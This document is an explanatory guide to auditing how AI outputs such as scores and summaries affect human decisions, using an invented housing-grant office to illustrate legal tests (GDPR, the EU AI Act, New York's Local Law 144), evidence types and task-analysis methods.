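# Auditing where AI outputs enter human decisions

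## What an audit of AI influence on decisions looks for

An audit of AI influence on decisions examines whether an AI system's outputs affect what an organisation decides, and at which steps. Such audits typically follow a claim that a person makes the decision and the system only assists. An AI output is anything the system passes to a person or another system, such as a score, ranking, summary, draft or answer. A decision point is a step where someone or something settles a matter that affects what happens next. The auditor looks for the decision points that outputs reach, and then for the difference the outputs make there.

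In an invented example, a city office decides 1,000 applications a year for an emergency housing grant. A tool scores each application from 0 to 100, with higher scores for stronger cases. A caseworker decides, and a supervisor reviews the refusals. When residents ask about the tool, the office answers that "a caseworker decides".

That answer fits several very different offices. In one, caseworkers read the whole file, write down a decision and only then glance at the score, if at all. In another, they grant applications that score 60 or more, refuse the rest, and open the file only for cases near the line. In a third, software might sort the applications by score, and the year's money might run out before caseworkers reach the bottom of the list. Caseworkers there would still make every decision, but the score would determine who got nothing, because the applicants at the bottom would miss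 out without anyone refusing them.

### Four findings

An auditor of the housing office could report that an AI output exists, that it reaches the decision-maker, that it changes the decision, or that it settles the case before any person sees it. Each finding needs its own evidence, because establishing one does not establish the next.

Showing that an AI output exists is easy and establishes little. A contract or a screenshot is enough to prove that the housing tool produces scores. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions "that can influence physical or virtual environments" (*Article 3*, as shown on the European Commission's page in May 2026). Under that definition, every AI system has outputs that *can* influence something.

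To show that the score reaches the decision-maker, the auditor has to find an entry point, which is a place in the process where an AI output becomes available to whoever decides. The score might sit in a database that no caseworker opens, or it might appear in red beside the applicant's name.

Change is harder to establish, because an auditor has to compare the actual decision with the one the same person would have made without the output. The difference between the two is the output's influence. Organisations more often know the agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the output. Suppose that caseworkers follow the 60-point line in 900 of the 1,000 cases. If they would have made the same 1,000 decisions from the files alone, the score had no influence on the outcomes. If they would have decided 150 cases the other way without it, the score changed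 15% of the outcomes. The agreement rate is 90% in both scenarios. The 100 mismatches don't prove that the score had no influence in those cases either, since a caseworker who distrusts the tool may look harder at an applicant with a score of 62 and refuse someone she would otherwise have approved.

The office presumably bought the tool to influence decisions, and that influence can improve them, as when a score leads a caseworker to notice an eviction date she had overlooked. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking even when it is wrong. Researchers have measured this tendency in experiments.

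If an AI output settles a case before any person sees it, the audit has no human decision to compare with the output. This happens when a system automatically refuses everyone who scores below 20. It also happens when staff work down a list sorted by score and the budget runs out before they reach the end. The second situation is easier to miss because no one programmed a refusal.

Some arrangements also put a person in the process without giving that person anything to decide. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a strict test for this, which they take from computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. They treat the whole process as a program that at certain points hands a question to an outside source and continues with the answer. The outside source is the human. A question counts as a "real query" only if the process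 can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The power to halt the process with no output does not count. On this basis they distinguish three arrangements:

- trivial monitoring, in which the person answers no real queries and can only let the process run or stop it;
- endpoint action, in which the person answers exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output;
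- involved interaction, in which the process puts more than one real query to the person, with no necessary limit on the number.

Their example is a route planner. A driver who can accept or reject a single route is monitoring, one who picks from several routes takes an endpoint action, and one who works with the planner from the choice of destination onwards is involved throughout. In the housing office, a caseworker who can only release or hold back a refusal letter that software has drafted is monitoring, while one who chooses between a grant and a refusal takes an endpoint action.

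The test measures how much freedom a person has to decide, not whether the person uses it. A caseworker who is free to choose but follows the score in all 1,000 cases still counts as taking an endpoint action. Chiodo and colleagues concede that the arrangements are hard to tell apart in practice and that apparent involvement can be a facade. An auditor can therefore use the test to rule out human control, but can hardly use it to confirm that control exists.

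### Direct and indirect entry

An AI output enters a decision directly when the decision-maker sees it, as the caseworker does when the score is on her screen. It enters indirectly when it reaches the decision-maker through someone else's work. Suppose the supervisor's screen shows no scores, but the caseworker has seen a score of 34 and writes in her note that there is "limited evidence of urgency". The supervisor reads the note, finds it reasonable and upholds the refusal. The score may have shaped the only account of the case that the supervisor read, even though the records suggest that two people looked at the case independently. Supervisors in this office review only refusals, so if a score is too high and leads to a mistaken grant, no second person reviews the decision.

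Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, give this idea an exact form. They describe a decision process as a network of sites, which hold information, and channels, which turn the information at some sites into information at others. The channels all run in one direction, so the sites have an order. The downstream of a site *a*, written ↓(*a*), is *a* itself together with everything that comes after it along the channels, and the upstream ↑(*a*) is *a* with everything that leads to it. A site *a* reaches a site *b* if *b* lies in ↓(*a*), and the path between them is

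π(*a*, *b*) = ↓(*a*) ∩ ↑(*b*).

In the housing office, a path runs from the score through the caseworker's note to the supervisor's ruling. The score can therefore influence the ruling, whatever the supervisor's screen displays. The network alone is not enough to determine whether a particular note carried anything over from the score.

Indirect entry matters most where people record little. Brännström and colleagues studied a Swedish municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool. In its existing process for senior posts, recruiters and hiring managers graded applicants separately, then met to agree on a shortlist. They did not formally record the reasons for selection. If a participant had based a grade on a tool's score, the score would have entered the meeting indirectly, and an auditor would have found little evidence of this in the file.

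### Which part of the work the output takes over

Outputs also differ in the kind of work they do for the decision-maker. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split this work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, whereas an influential older scale had a single line of ten levels, with human control falling as automation rose. They wrote for people deciding what to automate and how far, and they stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An auditor can use the same stages to describe a system already in place.

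| AI output | Stage | In the housing office | What the caseworker still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result | Acquiring information | The tool retrieves earlier letters from the household | Reads, weighs, decides, acts |
| Summary | Analysing information | The tool condenses a 40-page file to half a page | Weighs, decides, acts |
| Ranking | Selecting a decision | The tool orders applicants for a limited fund | Accepts or changes the order, acts |
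| Automatic refusal | Carrying out the decision | Software sends the letter below a score of 20 | Nothing, unless the applicant complains |

The stage an AI output belongs to depends on how it is used. A score alone is analysis, but the same score with a rule to grant at 60 comes close to selecting the decision. A ranking is also analysis if caseworkers use it only as the order in which to read cases, at least while there is enough money for everyone. An automatic refusal is both selection and execution, because refusal has to be selected before the letter is sent.

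The table does not rank the stages by influence, and search is not necessarily the least harmful. A caseworker can argue with a recommendation she dislikes, but if the search misses a doctor's letter or the summary omits it, she sees nothing to argue with. An office that says its tool "only summarises" has identified the stage where it uses the tool, but has not shown how much the summaries affect its decisions.

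Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with machines, agree with a fellow researcher that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They also agree that the models' predictions fit poorly with real-life observations. It is therefore safer to use the four stages to label where an output enters a decision than to predict what people will do with it.

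### Procedures, practice and stability

An auditor who asks the housing office how it works will probably receive a manual. The manual describes work as imagined, which is what procedures prescribe and managers picture, rather than work as done, which is what people actually do. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s. He observes that people usually write plans and procedures away from the workplace and without up-to-date knowledge of it, so they get little feedback when the work differs from the plan. Suppose the manual tells caseworkers to read the file before consulting the score. If the list of new cases has a score column, even caseworkers acting in good faith can't follow that order, because they see the score before they open a file.

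The gap need not mean that the staff are at fault. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams present the two concepts as a way to compare what people do with what others expect them to do, without insisting that either is right. Auditors also have reason to be cautious because Hollnagel lists auditing, along with design and planning, among the activities that rely on imagined work.

How long a description stays accurate depends on the setting. A work domain is stable if its goals, roles, tools and kinds of case change slowly enough for a description to remain true. Hollnagel thinks that people can keep working conditions within narrow limits only in highly regular production, such as that of chips and pharmaceuticals, and that conditions elsewhere, including in aviation, are rarely stable. Rasmussen, Pejtersen and Schmidt concluded in a report for the Danish laboratory Risø that designers cannot start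 from an analysis of existing procedures where work depends on staff who adapt to changing requirements and tools. Stability is a matter of degree, though. The housing office, with its one form, one score and one screen, is fairly stable, so a careful description from March has a good chance of still being accurate in September.

General-purpose AI weakens that expectation. These are systems, such as a chat assistant built on a large language model, that people can use for many tasks the maker did not specify. EU law separates the provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it. In the European Commission's text, a system's "intended purpose" is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. An auditor can learn roughly where to look from the scoring tool's intended purpose,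 but very little from a chat assistant's. A caseworker may use the assistant to translate a landlord's letter or to ask whether mould counts as an emergency, and neither use appears in a plan of the grant process.

### Why a test of the tool is not enough

Many assessments of AI systems examine the tool alone. The assessor runs it on past cases, counts the errors and compares error or refusal rates between groups of people. An audit of influence examines whether the tool's output changes people's decisions. Error rates can't show this, because a very accurate tool may change hundreds of decisions, while an inaccurate one that no one reads changes none.

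In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) define the framing trap as the failure to model the entire system over which a social criterion, such as fairness, is supposed to hold. They distinguish three frames. In the algorithmic frame, an analyst measures accuracy by comparing outputs with labels. The data frame also covers the inputs and outputs themselves, and most formal measures of fairness belong here. Only the sociotechnical frame includes the people and institutions that act on the output.

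One example is a risk score for judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial. A developer may guarantee that, at given thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will not exceed some percentage. But judges follow the score in some cases and ignore it in others, which shifts the effective threshold, so the guarantee may fail. If a judge departs from the score more readily for one kind of defendant, the guarantee may not be valid at all.

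Suppose the housing office has 500 applicants born locally and 500 born abroad, and the vendor promises a gap in refusal rates of at most 3 percentage points. At the 60-point line, the tool recommends refusing 200 locally born applicants (40%) and 210 born abroad (42%), so it meets the promise. Caseworkers then overturn 50 of the recommended refusals for locally born applicants and 10 for those born abroad, and accept all the recommended grants. The office ends up refusing 150 locally born applicants (30%) and 200 born abroad (40%), a gap of 10 points, even though the tool is as fair as it was when the vendor tested it. Caseworkers could also have closed the gap, and nobody can tell from the vendor's test which they will do.

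Brännström and colleagues extend the point to assessments of AI systems in general, where the trap is to infer from the properties of one component that the whole process complies with the rules. The component still needs to be tested, because an auditor who learns that the score changed 150 decisions needs to know how accurate and how biased the score is before she can judge whether those changes hurt anyone.

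### Kinds of evidence

The evidence an auditor can collect falls into six kinds, each suited to its own question:

- Declarations, such as public registers and notices to applicants: which systems does the organisation acknowledge, what role does it claim for them, and what follows under the legal tests that apply?
- Task analyses, which describe work as goals, steps and the information each step needs: where in the work could an output come in?
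- Information-flow maps, which are diagrams of what information exists in a decision process, how people and systems transform it and what it feeds into: which decision points can an output reach, directly or through a colleague's work?
- Field studies: what do people do with the output on an ordinary day, and how far is that from the manual?
- Experiments: do people decide differently with the output than without it?
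- Logs and other records of deployed systems: what did the system display in a given case, when did it do so, what did the person then enter, and which cases did no one open?

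## Legal tests and organisations' own declarations

The first evidence an auditor receives is usually the organisation's own declaration, such as "a caseworker decides". Such declarations are also the weakest evidence, because they come from the organisation being audited, often before anyone has used the system. But organisations tend to word them with a legal threshold in mind, and these thresholds differ a good deal in how much influence the AI output must have on the decision.

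### How much influence each law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. On a literal reading, an organisation can avoid the article by putting a person at the end of the process. Chiodo and colleagues read the article as a general ban on trivial monitoring, with an endpoint action as the accepted way to avoid the ban.

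*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, made it harder for organisations to avoid the rules on automated decisions by saying that someone else decides. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The housing office gives residents the same kind of answer.

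The Court did not consider this decisive. It split Article 22 into three conditions: a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. It held that "decision" covers the calculation of a credit score. SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically, which met the second condition. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on the score in this way, the calculation is itself the decision. A loan officer's later review does not affect the second condition, because the automated decision came before it.

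The Court rejected SCHUFA's reading mainly because it would leave OQ with no way to get an explanation of the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates it. On the Court's reading, such scoring is unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

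The judgment sets no numerical threshold for "strongly", a word the Court took from the German court's question. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counts as a decision because of a factual finding that refusals were nearly automatic. A score that lenders followed less closely might fall outside the article. The finding about refusals is closer to an agreement rate than to a measure of influence.

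The EU's AI Act sorts systems before anyone uses them. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, which would cover the housing grant. A system with a listed use counts as high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 6* page as it stood in May 2026. The Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 53*, explains that such a system has no impact on the substance of a decision, and therefore none on its outcome. To qualify for the exemption, the system must be intended for at least one of four purposes:

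- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improving the result of work a person has already finished, such as polishing the language of a letter;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files.

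The fourth purpose, preparatory work, does not closely match what an auditor needs to know. The preamble gives searching as an example, but a faulty search can change a decision without the caseworker noticing.

The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which under the GDPR means automatically processing personal data to evaluate, for example, a person's health, behaviour or economic situation. A tool that scores a household's need from its income and rent arrears almost certainly does this. The housing tool would then be high-risk even if no caseworker looked at the score.

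The provider, usually the vendor, makes the first assessment, based on the system's intended purpose. Arthur Cox, a law firm, notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it. The guidelines also treat several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision, so a vendor gains nothing by splitting a scoring tool into modules. Another firm, Freshfields, reports that human involvement cannot by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, though it may support an argument that the system's role is only preparatory.

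Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a vendor also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its sales material promotes them. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently ruling out high-risk uses, the system will count as intended for those uses too. An office that changes a tool's purpose can take on the provider's duties. This could happen if the housing office bought software to file applications and then began to refuse people based on how it sorted them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

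Three further articles impose duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias and being able to disregard or reverse an output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out, and to tell affected people that the system makes or assists decisions about them. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and comes closest of the three to requiring an account of the system's influence. If a vendor's tool qualifies for the exemption, Article 14 does not apply to the vendor, and Articles 26 and 86 do not apply to its customers.

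None of this binds the housing office yet. The EU's AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. According to the European Commission draft, providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older systems intended for public use comply.

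North American rules use different tests. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's implementing rule, a tool meets that description if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer using such a tool must commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary and notify candidates.

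California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses already using such technology for significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must review it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

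Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal institutions, has the lowest threshold because it covers technology that assists human decision-makers' judgement as well as technology that replaces it. Institutions must complete an impact assessment and publish the results. If the assessment puts a system in the top two of four impact levels, a person must make the final decision.

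| Rule | Who must comply | Influence that brings a tool within the rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that process personal data | The decision is solely automated, or someone draws strongly on an automated score | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Providers, then deployers, of tools for listed uses | Material influence on the outcome; none needed if the tool profiles people | December 2027 |
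| Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies in New York City | The output stands alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | 2023 |
| California's rules | Businesses making significant decisions about people | No person reviews the output with the knowledge and authority to depart from it | January 2027 |
| Canada's directive | Federal institutions | Assisting the decision-maker is enough | 2019 |

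### One score under three tests

Suppose the housing office adopts a points sheet and gives a grant to every application with at least 90 points. Caseworkers award up to 40 points for urgency and up to 35 for low income, and the tool's score contributes up to 25. Nearly every applicant has an eviction notice and very little money, and so gets the full 75 points from the caseworker. These applicants need 15 more points from the tool, which requires a score of at least 60. Of the 1,000 applicants, 400 score below 60. Caseworkers make exceptions for 20 of them and refuse the other 380, or 95%.

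New York's test covers hiring, but an auditor can use it for comparison. The score has the least weight of three criteria, and nobody relies on it alone or uses it to overrule any other conclusion. Under that test, the office could truthfully declare that the tool does not substantially assist its decisions.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, the answer is probably the opposite, because a refusal rate of 95% among low scorers looks very much like "almost all cases". However, SCHUFA was a separate company that passed scores to lenders. If the vendor only runs the tool on the city's behalf, a court might look directly at whether the caseworkers play a real part in the decision.

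The AI Act classes the tool as high-risk because it profiles applicants, regardless of the weights or the refusals. If the tool only checked whether the right documents were attached, the vendor could claim the exemption for a narrow procedural task.

New York's test gives the wrong result here because it relies on the criteria's assigned weights. When everyone gets nearly the same marks on the heavier criteria, the lightest one decides who gets the grant. The SCHUFA test could err in the other direction, since caseworkers reading the files without the score might have refused the same 380 people. So an auditor who knows a tool's status under each law still doesn't know how many decisions it changed.

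### What declarations reveal in practice

Local Law 144 is the best-studied rule that depends on what organisations say about their own tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

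That figure doesn't show how many employers broke the law. Some of the other 373 presumably did, but others may have used no automated tool, or used one and concluded that it didn't substantially assist their decisions. The law leaves that conclusion to employers and doesn't make them publish it, so nobody outside can tell these groups apart, which is what the researchers meant by "null compliance".

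A later official review, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller's office, 2025), came to a similar view of the enforcement. The city department responsible relied largely on complaints. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Although these cases were not proven, the difference is large for a check on public documents.

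Even with full compliance, the law would provide little evidence of how much a tool influences recruiters' decisions. The bias audits it requires compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, or how often it scores them above the median. They don't record how often recruiters followed the tool, or what recruiters would have done without it.

Public algorithm registers, in which government bodies list and describe their systems, also have gaps. For *Focus on AI in central government*, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) asked 70 organisations about their AI systems and counted 433, of which only 5% were in the national algorithm register. Some of these systems were experiments, and the true total may be higher because the organisations reported their own systems. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025)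 reported that the central register held 33 records in January 2025, nearly a year after registration became mandatory for government departments.

An auditor can therefore put some trust in a register entry, which at least shows that the organisation admits to having the system, but a missing entry is very little evidence that no system exists. If the register lists no tool for the housing office, the auditor still has to ask the purchasing department and the caseworkers whether the office has one.

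### The incentive to declare a tool advisory

Most of these rules reduce an organisation's obligations if it can say that its tool only assists a human decision. A New York employer that decides its tool gives only minor assistance doesn't have to have it audited or give notice. Under the AI Act text of May 2026, a vendor that claims the exemption avoids the much heavier requirements for high-risk systems, but it still has to document its assessment, register the system and show the documents to the authorities on request. A California business can avoid the rules by showing that a person with enough knowledge and authority reviews each output. In Canada, however, calling a tool advisory doesn't take it outside the directive.

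Calling an AI system advisory can also shift blame to the caseworker, because a wrong refusal then looks like her mistake. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a person in the process can become a scapegoat who shields the company behind the technology, even when she had little control over the failure. An organisation may prefer the advisory description without being dishonest. Its managers may sincerely believe it because they have read the manual but never watched anyone work through a list of scored applications.

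Self-declaration is nonetheless quick and cheap, and the vendor knows more about the product than a regulator does. An authority that had to examine every document sorter and translation tool before sale would have less time for the systems that decide who gets housing. Even a flawed declaration may well be the only information available.

A declaration also records an organisation's position so that someone can check it later. Under the AI Act, a provider must write down its reasons before the system goes on the market, which makes it harder to invent better ones after a complaint. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) combine self-assessment with registration and monitoring, and cover protection against circumvention separately.

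How much an auditor can later check depends on how the declaration is worded. She can test "Caseworkers record a decision before the score appears" against the screen and the system's records, and may find it false, whereas "The tool supports our caseworkers" is compatible with almost anything they might do. She should press for statements that specify which output is shown, who sees it, when, and what that person may do about it. She should also ask the vendor and the office separately. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), based on work with a public-sector recruitment tool, cautions that the boundary between provider and deployer is rarely clear-cut and that documentation may not reflect actual use.

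### What audits of AI systems examine

If an organisation's declarations are weak, it may offer an audit report instead, but the report's usefulness depends on which parts of the system the auditors examined. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* and found 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Of these, 87.9% covered the data, 67.2% the model, 65.5% the output and 48.3% user interaction.

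The last figure probably overstates how many audits examine influence. Davis and colleagues' definition of user interaction includes human decision-making, but also people's beliefs and preferences, interface design, user training, and audits that users carry out themselves. An audit could therefore count without anyone checking whether the output changed a user's decision. The reviewers also excluded audits that examined only the model, so the share that covers users is likely to be lower across AI audits in general.

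Auditors assessed technical performance most often, in 69.0% of the documents, followed by transparency, in 56.9%. They assessed oversight, which the reviewers define as how clearly people hold and exercise the authority to decide, in only four documents (6.9%). Some auditors fell into the framing trap themselves by measuring the model and reporting the result as the performance of the whole system, as in an audit of melanoma classification software that relied on measures such as sensitivity.

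Of the documents reviewed, 65.5% conceptualise or propose an audit approach rather than apply an existing one, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. The searches date from November 2024, so they miss more recent work.

A few of the documents come close to addressing influence. In one, Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara examined a decision-support algorithm for child protection, including how social workers adjusted or kept their own risk scores when the algorithm's score differed. Such a comparison requires a judgement the worker formed before seeing the output and a record of what she did afterwards, and few declarations mention either.

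## Task analysis of work that includes an AI system

To compare a caseworker's own judgement with the one she reaches after seeing a score, an auditor must know the step at which she forms each. Task analysis is one way to find out. In hierarchical task analysis (HTA), a long-established version, the analyst breaks a goal into subgoals and operations and adds plans that state when people carry out each one.

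### Why analysts moved from movements to goals

Annett and his colleagues developed hierarchical task analysis in the 1960s to train people who controlled processes in steel and petrochemical plants (Annett, *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, 2003). Until then, analysts had relied on time-and-motion study, which records a worker's movements. This was becoming inadequate because automation reduced physical effort but increased the mental effort of monitoring machines. An operator who watches a dial for an hour hardly moves, so a list of her movements leaves out most of her work.

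Hierarchical task analysis (HTA) starts from goals because people doing complex work often reach the same goal in different ways, and a list of actions can mislead anyone who doesn't know what the actions are for. A caseworker may phone a landlord in one case and read a court letter in another, both times to find out when a household will lose its home.

The purpose is to find where performance fails and to propose a remedy. Annett takes part of the reasoning from the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis. If the errors of a system's components are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

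σ²(total) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + … + σ²(*n*).

If three components have typical errors of 6, 2 and 1, the total variance is 36 + 4 + 1 = 41. Halving the largest error removes 27 of this, while eliminating the other two removes only 5. It is therefore worth finding the largest source of error first, and breaking a task into parts is a way to look for it.

### Operations and plans

The unit of analysis is the operation, which has four elements: a goal, an input that activates the goal, an action, and feedback that shows whether the person has reached the goal. When a caseworker checks an application for missing documents, the goal is a complete file and the input is a new application. The action is to compare the file with a checklist, and the feedback is a tick beside every item.

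Some operations have hardly any feedback. A caseworker who wrongly approves a grant will probably never find out, because no supervisor reviews the approval. She therefore has little chance to learn which high scores to distrust. Annett thinks analysts commonly underestimate feedback problems, partly because they write "do x" where they should write "achieve state x".

Plans give the order of the operations. Annett describes three main types:

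- a fixed sequence, such as registering an application before assessing it;
- a selective rule, such as sending refusals to the supervisor and grants to the payments desk;
- time-sharing, in which people pursue two or more goals at once, as when a naval team keeps scanning for submarines while it classifies a contact it has already found.

The naval study's compact notation uses > for a sequence, / for a choice, + for operations in parallel, and a colon for operations whose timing and order don't matter much.

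### The seven steps

Analysts may shorten the procedure Annett sets out, but he expects the results to be only as good as the effort they put in.

1. Decide the purpose of the analysis. In the housing office, it is to find where the score could affect a decision.
2. Agree with the people involved on the goals of the task and on how anyone could tell whether they have been met. Managers may want fast decisions and caseworkers accurate ones.
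3. Choose the sources of information, such as observation, interviews, manuals, performance records and simulations.
4. Collect the data and draft a table or diagram. The operations under each goal must not overlap, and together they must cover it completely.
5. Check the draft with the same people and correct it until they find no more mistakes or omissions.
6. Pick out the operations that matter for the purpose.
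7. Form hypotheses about what helps or harms performance and, if possible, test them.

The fifth step often brings out events that nobody mentioned at first, because people remember exceptions once they see their work laid out. The analyst may also find that workers with the same purpose follow slightly different plans. An auditor should record these differences instead of merging the plans into one. If one caseworker starts with the file and another with the score, the score may influence them differently.

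### The housing office in two levels

Annett notes that the concept of an operation applies equally to people and machines, so an analyst can list the scoring tool in the same table as the staff. In the version below, an operation is human if a person does it without any AI output, and AI if software does it alone. It is joint if the person doing it is looking at, or has in mind, an AI output or something that may derive from one.

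| Subgoal | Operation | Carried out by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare the file | 1.1 File the form | Human |
| | 1.2 Check that all documents are attached | Human |
| 2. Score the application | 2.1 Calculate the score | AI |
| | 2.2 Display it in the list of new cases | AI |
| 3. Assess the household's need | 3.1 Read the file | Human in the manual, joint in practice |
| | 3.2 Read the score | Joint |
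| | 3.3 Judge how urgent the case is | Joint |
| 4. Decide | 4.1 Choose a grant or a refusal | Joint |
| | 4.2 Write a note giving the reasons | Joint |
| 5. Review a refusal | 5.1 Read the caseworker's note | Joint |
| | 5.2 Uphold or reverse the refusal | Joint |

The overall plan is 1 > 2 > 3 > 4, followed by 5 if the caseworker refuses. The numbers identify operations and need not match the order of work. In the manual, the plan for subgoal 3 is 3.1 > 3.2 > 3.3. But the list of new cases has a score column, so caseworkers see the score before they read the file, and the plan in practice is 3.2 > 3.1 > 3.3. This changes the label of operation 3.1, because a caseworker who already knows that a household scored 34 may read its file less closely. An auditor who copied the labels from the manual would miss this change.

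The table marks subgoal 5 as joint because the supervisor relies on a note written by someone who had seen the score, though the office would probably call the subgoal human.

The division of work may also affect how well people and AI systems perform together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis, found that AI systems generally improved human performance, but the combination did not generally achieve synergy, meaning better results than either the human or the AI system alone. Both the improvement and the synergy were greater when people and AI systems divided the labour, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This is a comparison between studies, so other differences between them could explain part of the result.

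### When to stop dividing

An analyst could go on dividing operations indefinitely. "Read the score" contains "find the applicant's row", which contains "look at the screen". Annett's most general rule is to stop once the analysis provides all the information its purpose requires. He and Duncan also proposed a more specific rule in 1967, which is to stop when

*p* × *c*

is acceptably low, where *p* is the probability that the operation fails and *c* is the cost if it does. Analysts often lack data and have to estimate both.

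Suppose the housing office accepts an expected loss of up to €50 per application from any one operation. All the figures here are invented. Caseworkers misread the score in 2% of applications, and each misreading costs €5,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.02 × €5,000 = €100 per application, which is above the limit, so the analyst needs to divide the operation further. Clerks misfile a form in 1% of applications, and each error costs €200 in staff time. The expected loss is 0.01 × €200 = €2 per application, so the analyst can stop dividing that operation.

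Reading the score might then divide into three parts. Caseworkers look at the wrong row in 1.2% of cases (0.012 × 5,000 = 60), forget that higher scores mean stronger cases in 0.6% (30), and misread the digits in 0.2% (10). Only the first error exceeds the threshold, and the obvious remedy is to show the score on the applicant's own page.

The rule also lets an analyst make almost any risk look acceptable by dividing it finely enough and applying the threshold only to the smallest parts. If the three parts had been equally likely to fail, each would have scored about 33 and passed, although the total would still be 100.

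The rule has a more serious gap for an audit of influence. Because *p* is the probability of failure, it misses a caseworker who reads every score correctly and follows it without thinking, since that caseworker never fails at operation 3.2. The auditor could instead treat accepting a wrong score as a failure of operation 4.1. If the tool is badly wrong in 5% of cases and caseworkers accept 60% of those scores, then *p* = 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and the product is 150. But the 60% measures automation bias, and she cannot find that by dividing tasks further. She would do better to follow Annett's general rule and keep dividing tasks until she can say, for every joint operation, which output the person has seen and what that person can do about it.

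### Predicting how each operation could fail

SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach, adds a list of possible failures to HTA, which has none. David Embrey presented it in 1986, and analysts first used it in the nuclear and petrochemical industries. *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, by Harris, Stanton and colleagues, describes six steps. The analyst carries out an HTA, assigns each bottom-level operation to one of five types, and decides which of the failures listed for that type are credible. She then works out the consequences of each failure and whether a later step could correct it. Finally, she enters everything in a table, rates each failure's probability and seriousness as low, medium or high, and suggests remedies.

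| Type of operation | Some of the failures listed | Example in the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Omitted, mistimed, incomplete, carried out on the wrong object | A clerk files the form under another household |
| Retrieval | Information not obtained, wrong or incomplete | A caseworker reads the score in the row above |
| Checking | Omitted, incomplete, mistimed | A clerk doesn't notice that a doctor's letter is missing |
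| Selection | Omitted or wrong | A caseworker refuses a household that qualifies |
| Communication | Information not passed on, wrong or incomplete | The note leaves out the eviction date |

The recovery column is especially useful in this office. The analyst enters operation 5.2 for a wrong refusal, because the supervisor may reverse it there, but she has to enter "none" for a wrong grant because no operation corrects it.

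Harris and colleagues applied the method to an automatic landing in a modern airliner. Their example table includes the failure of setting the airspeed with the heading knob. Of the 46 pilots who answered a separate survey, 78% said they had made this error.

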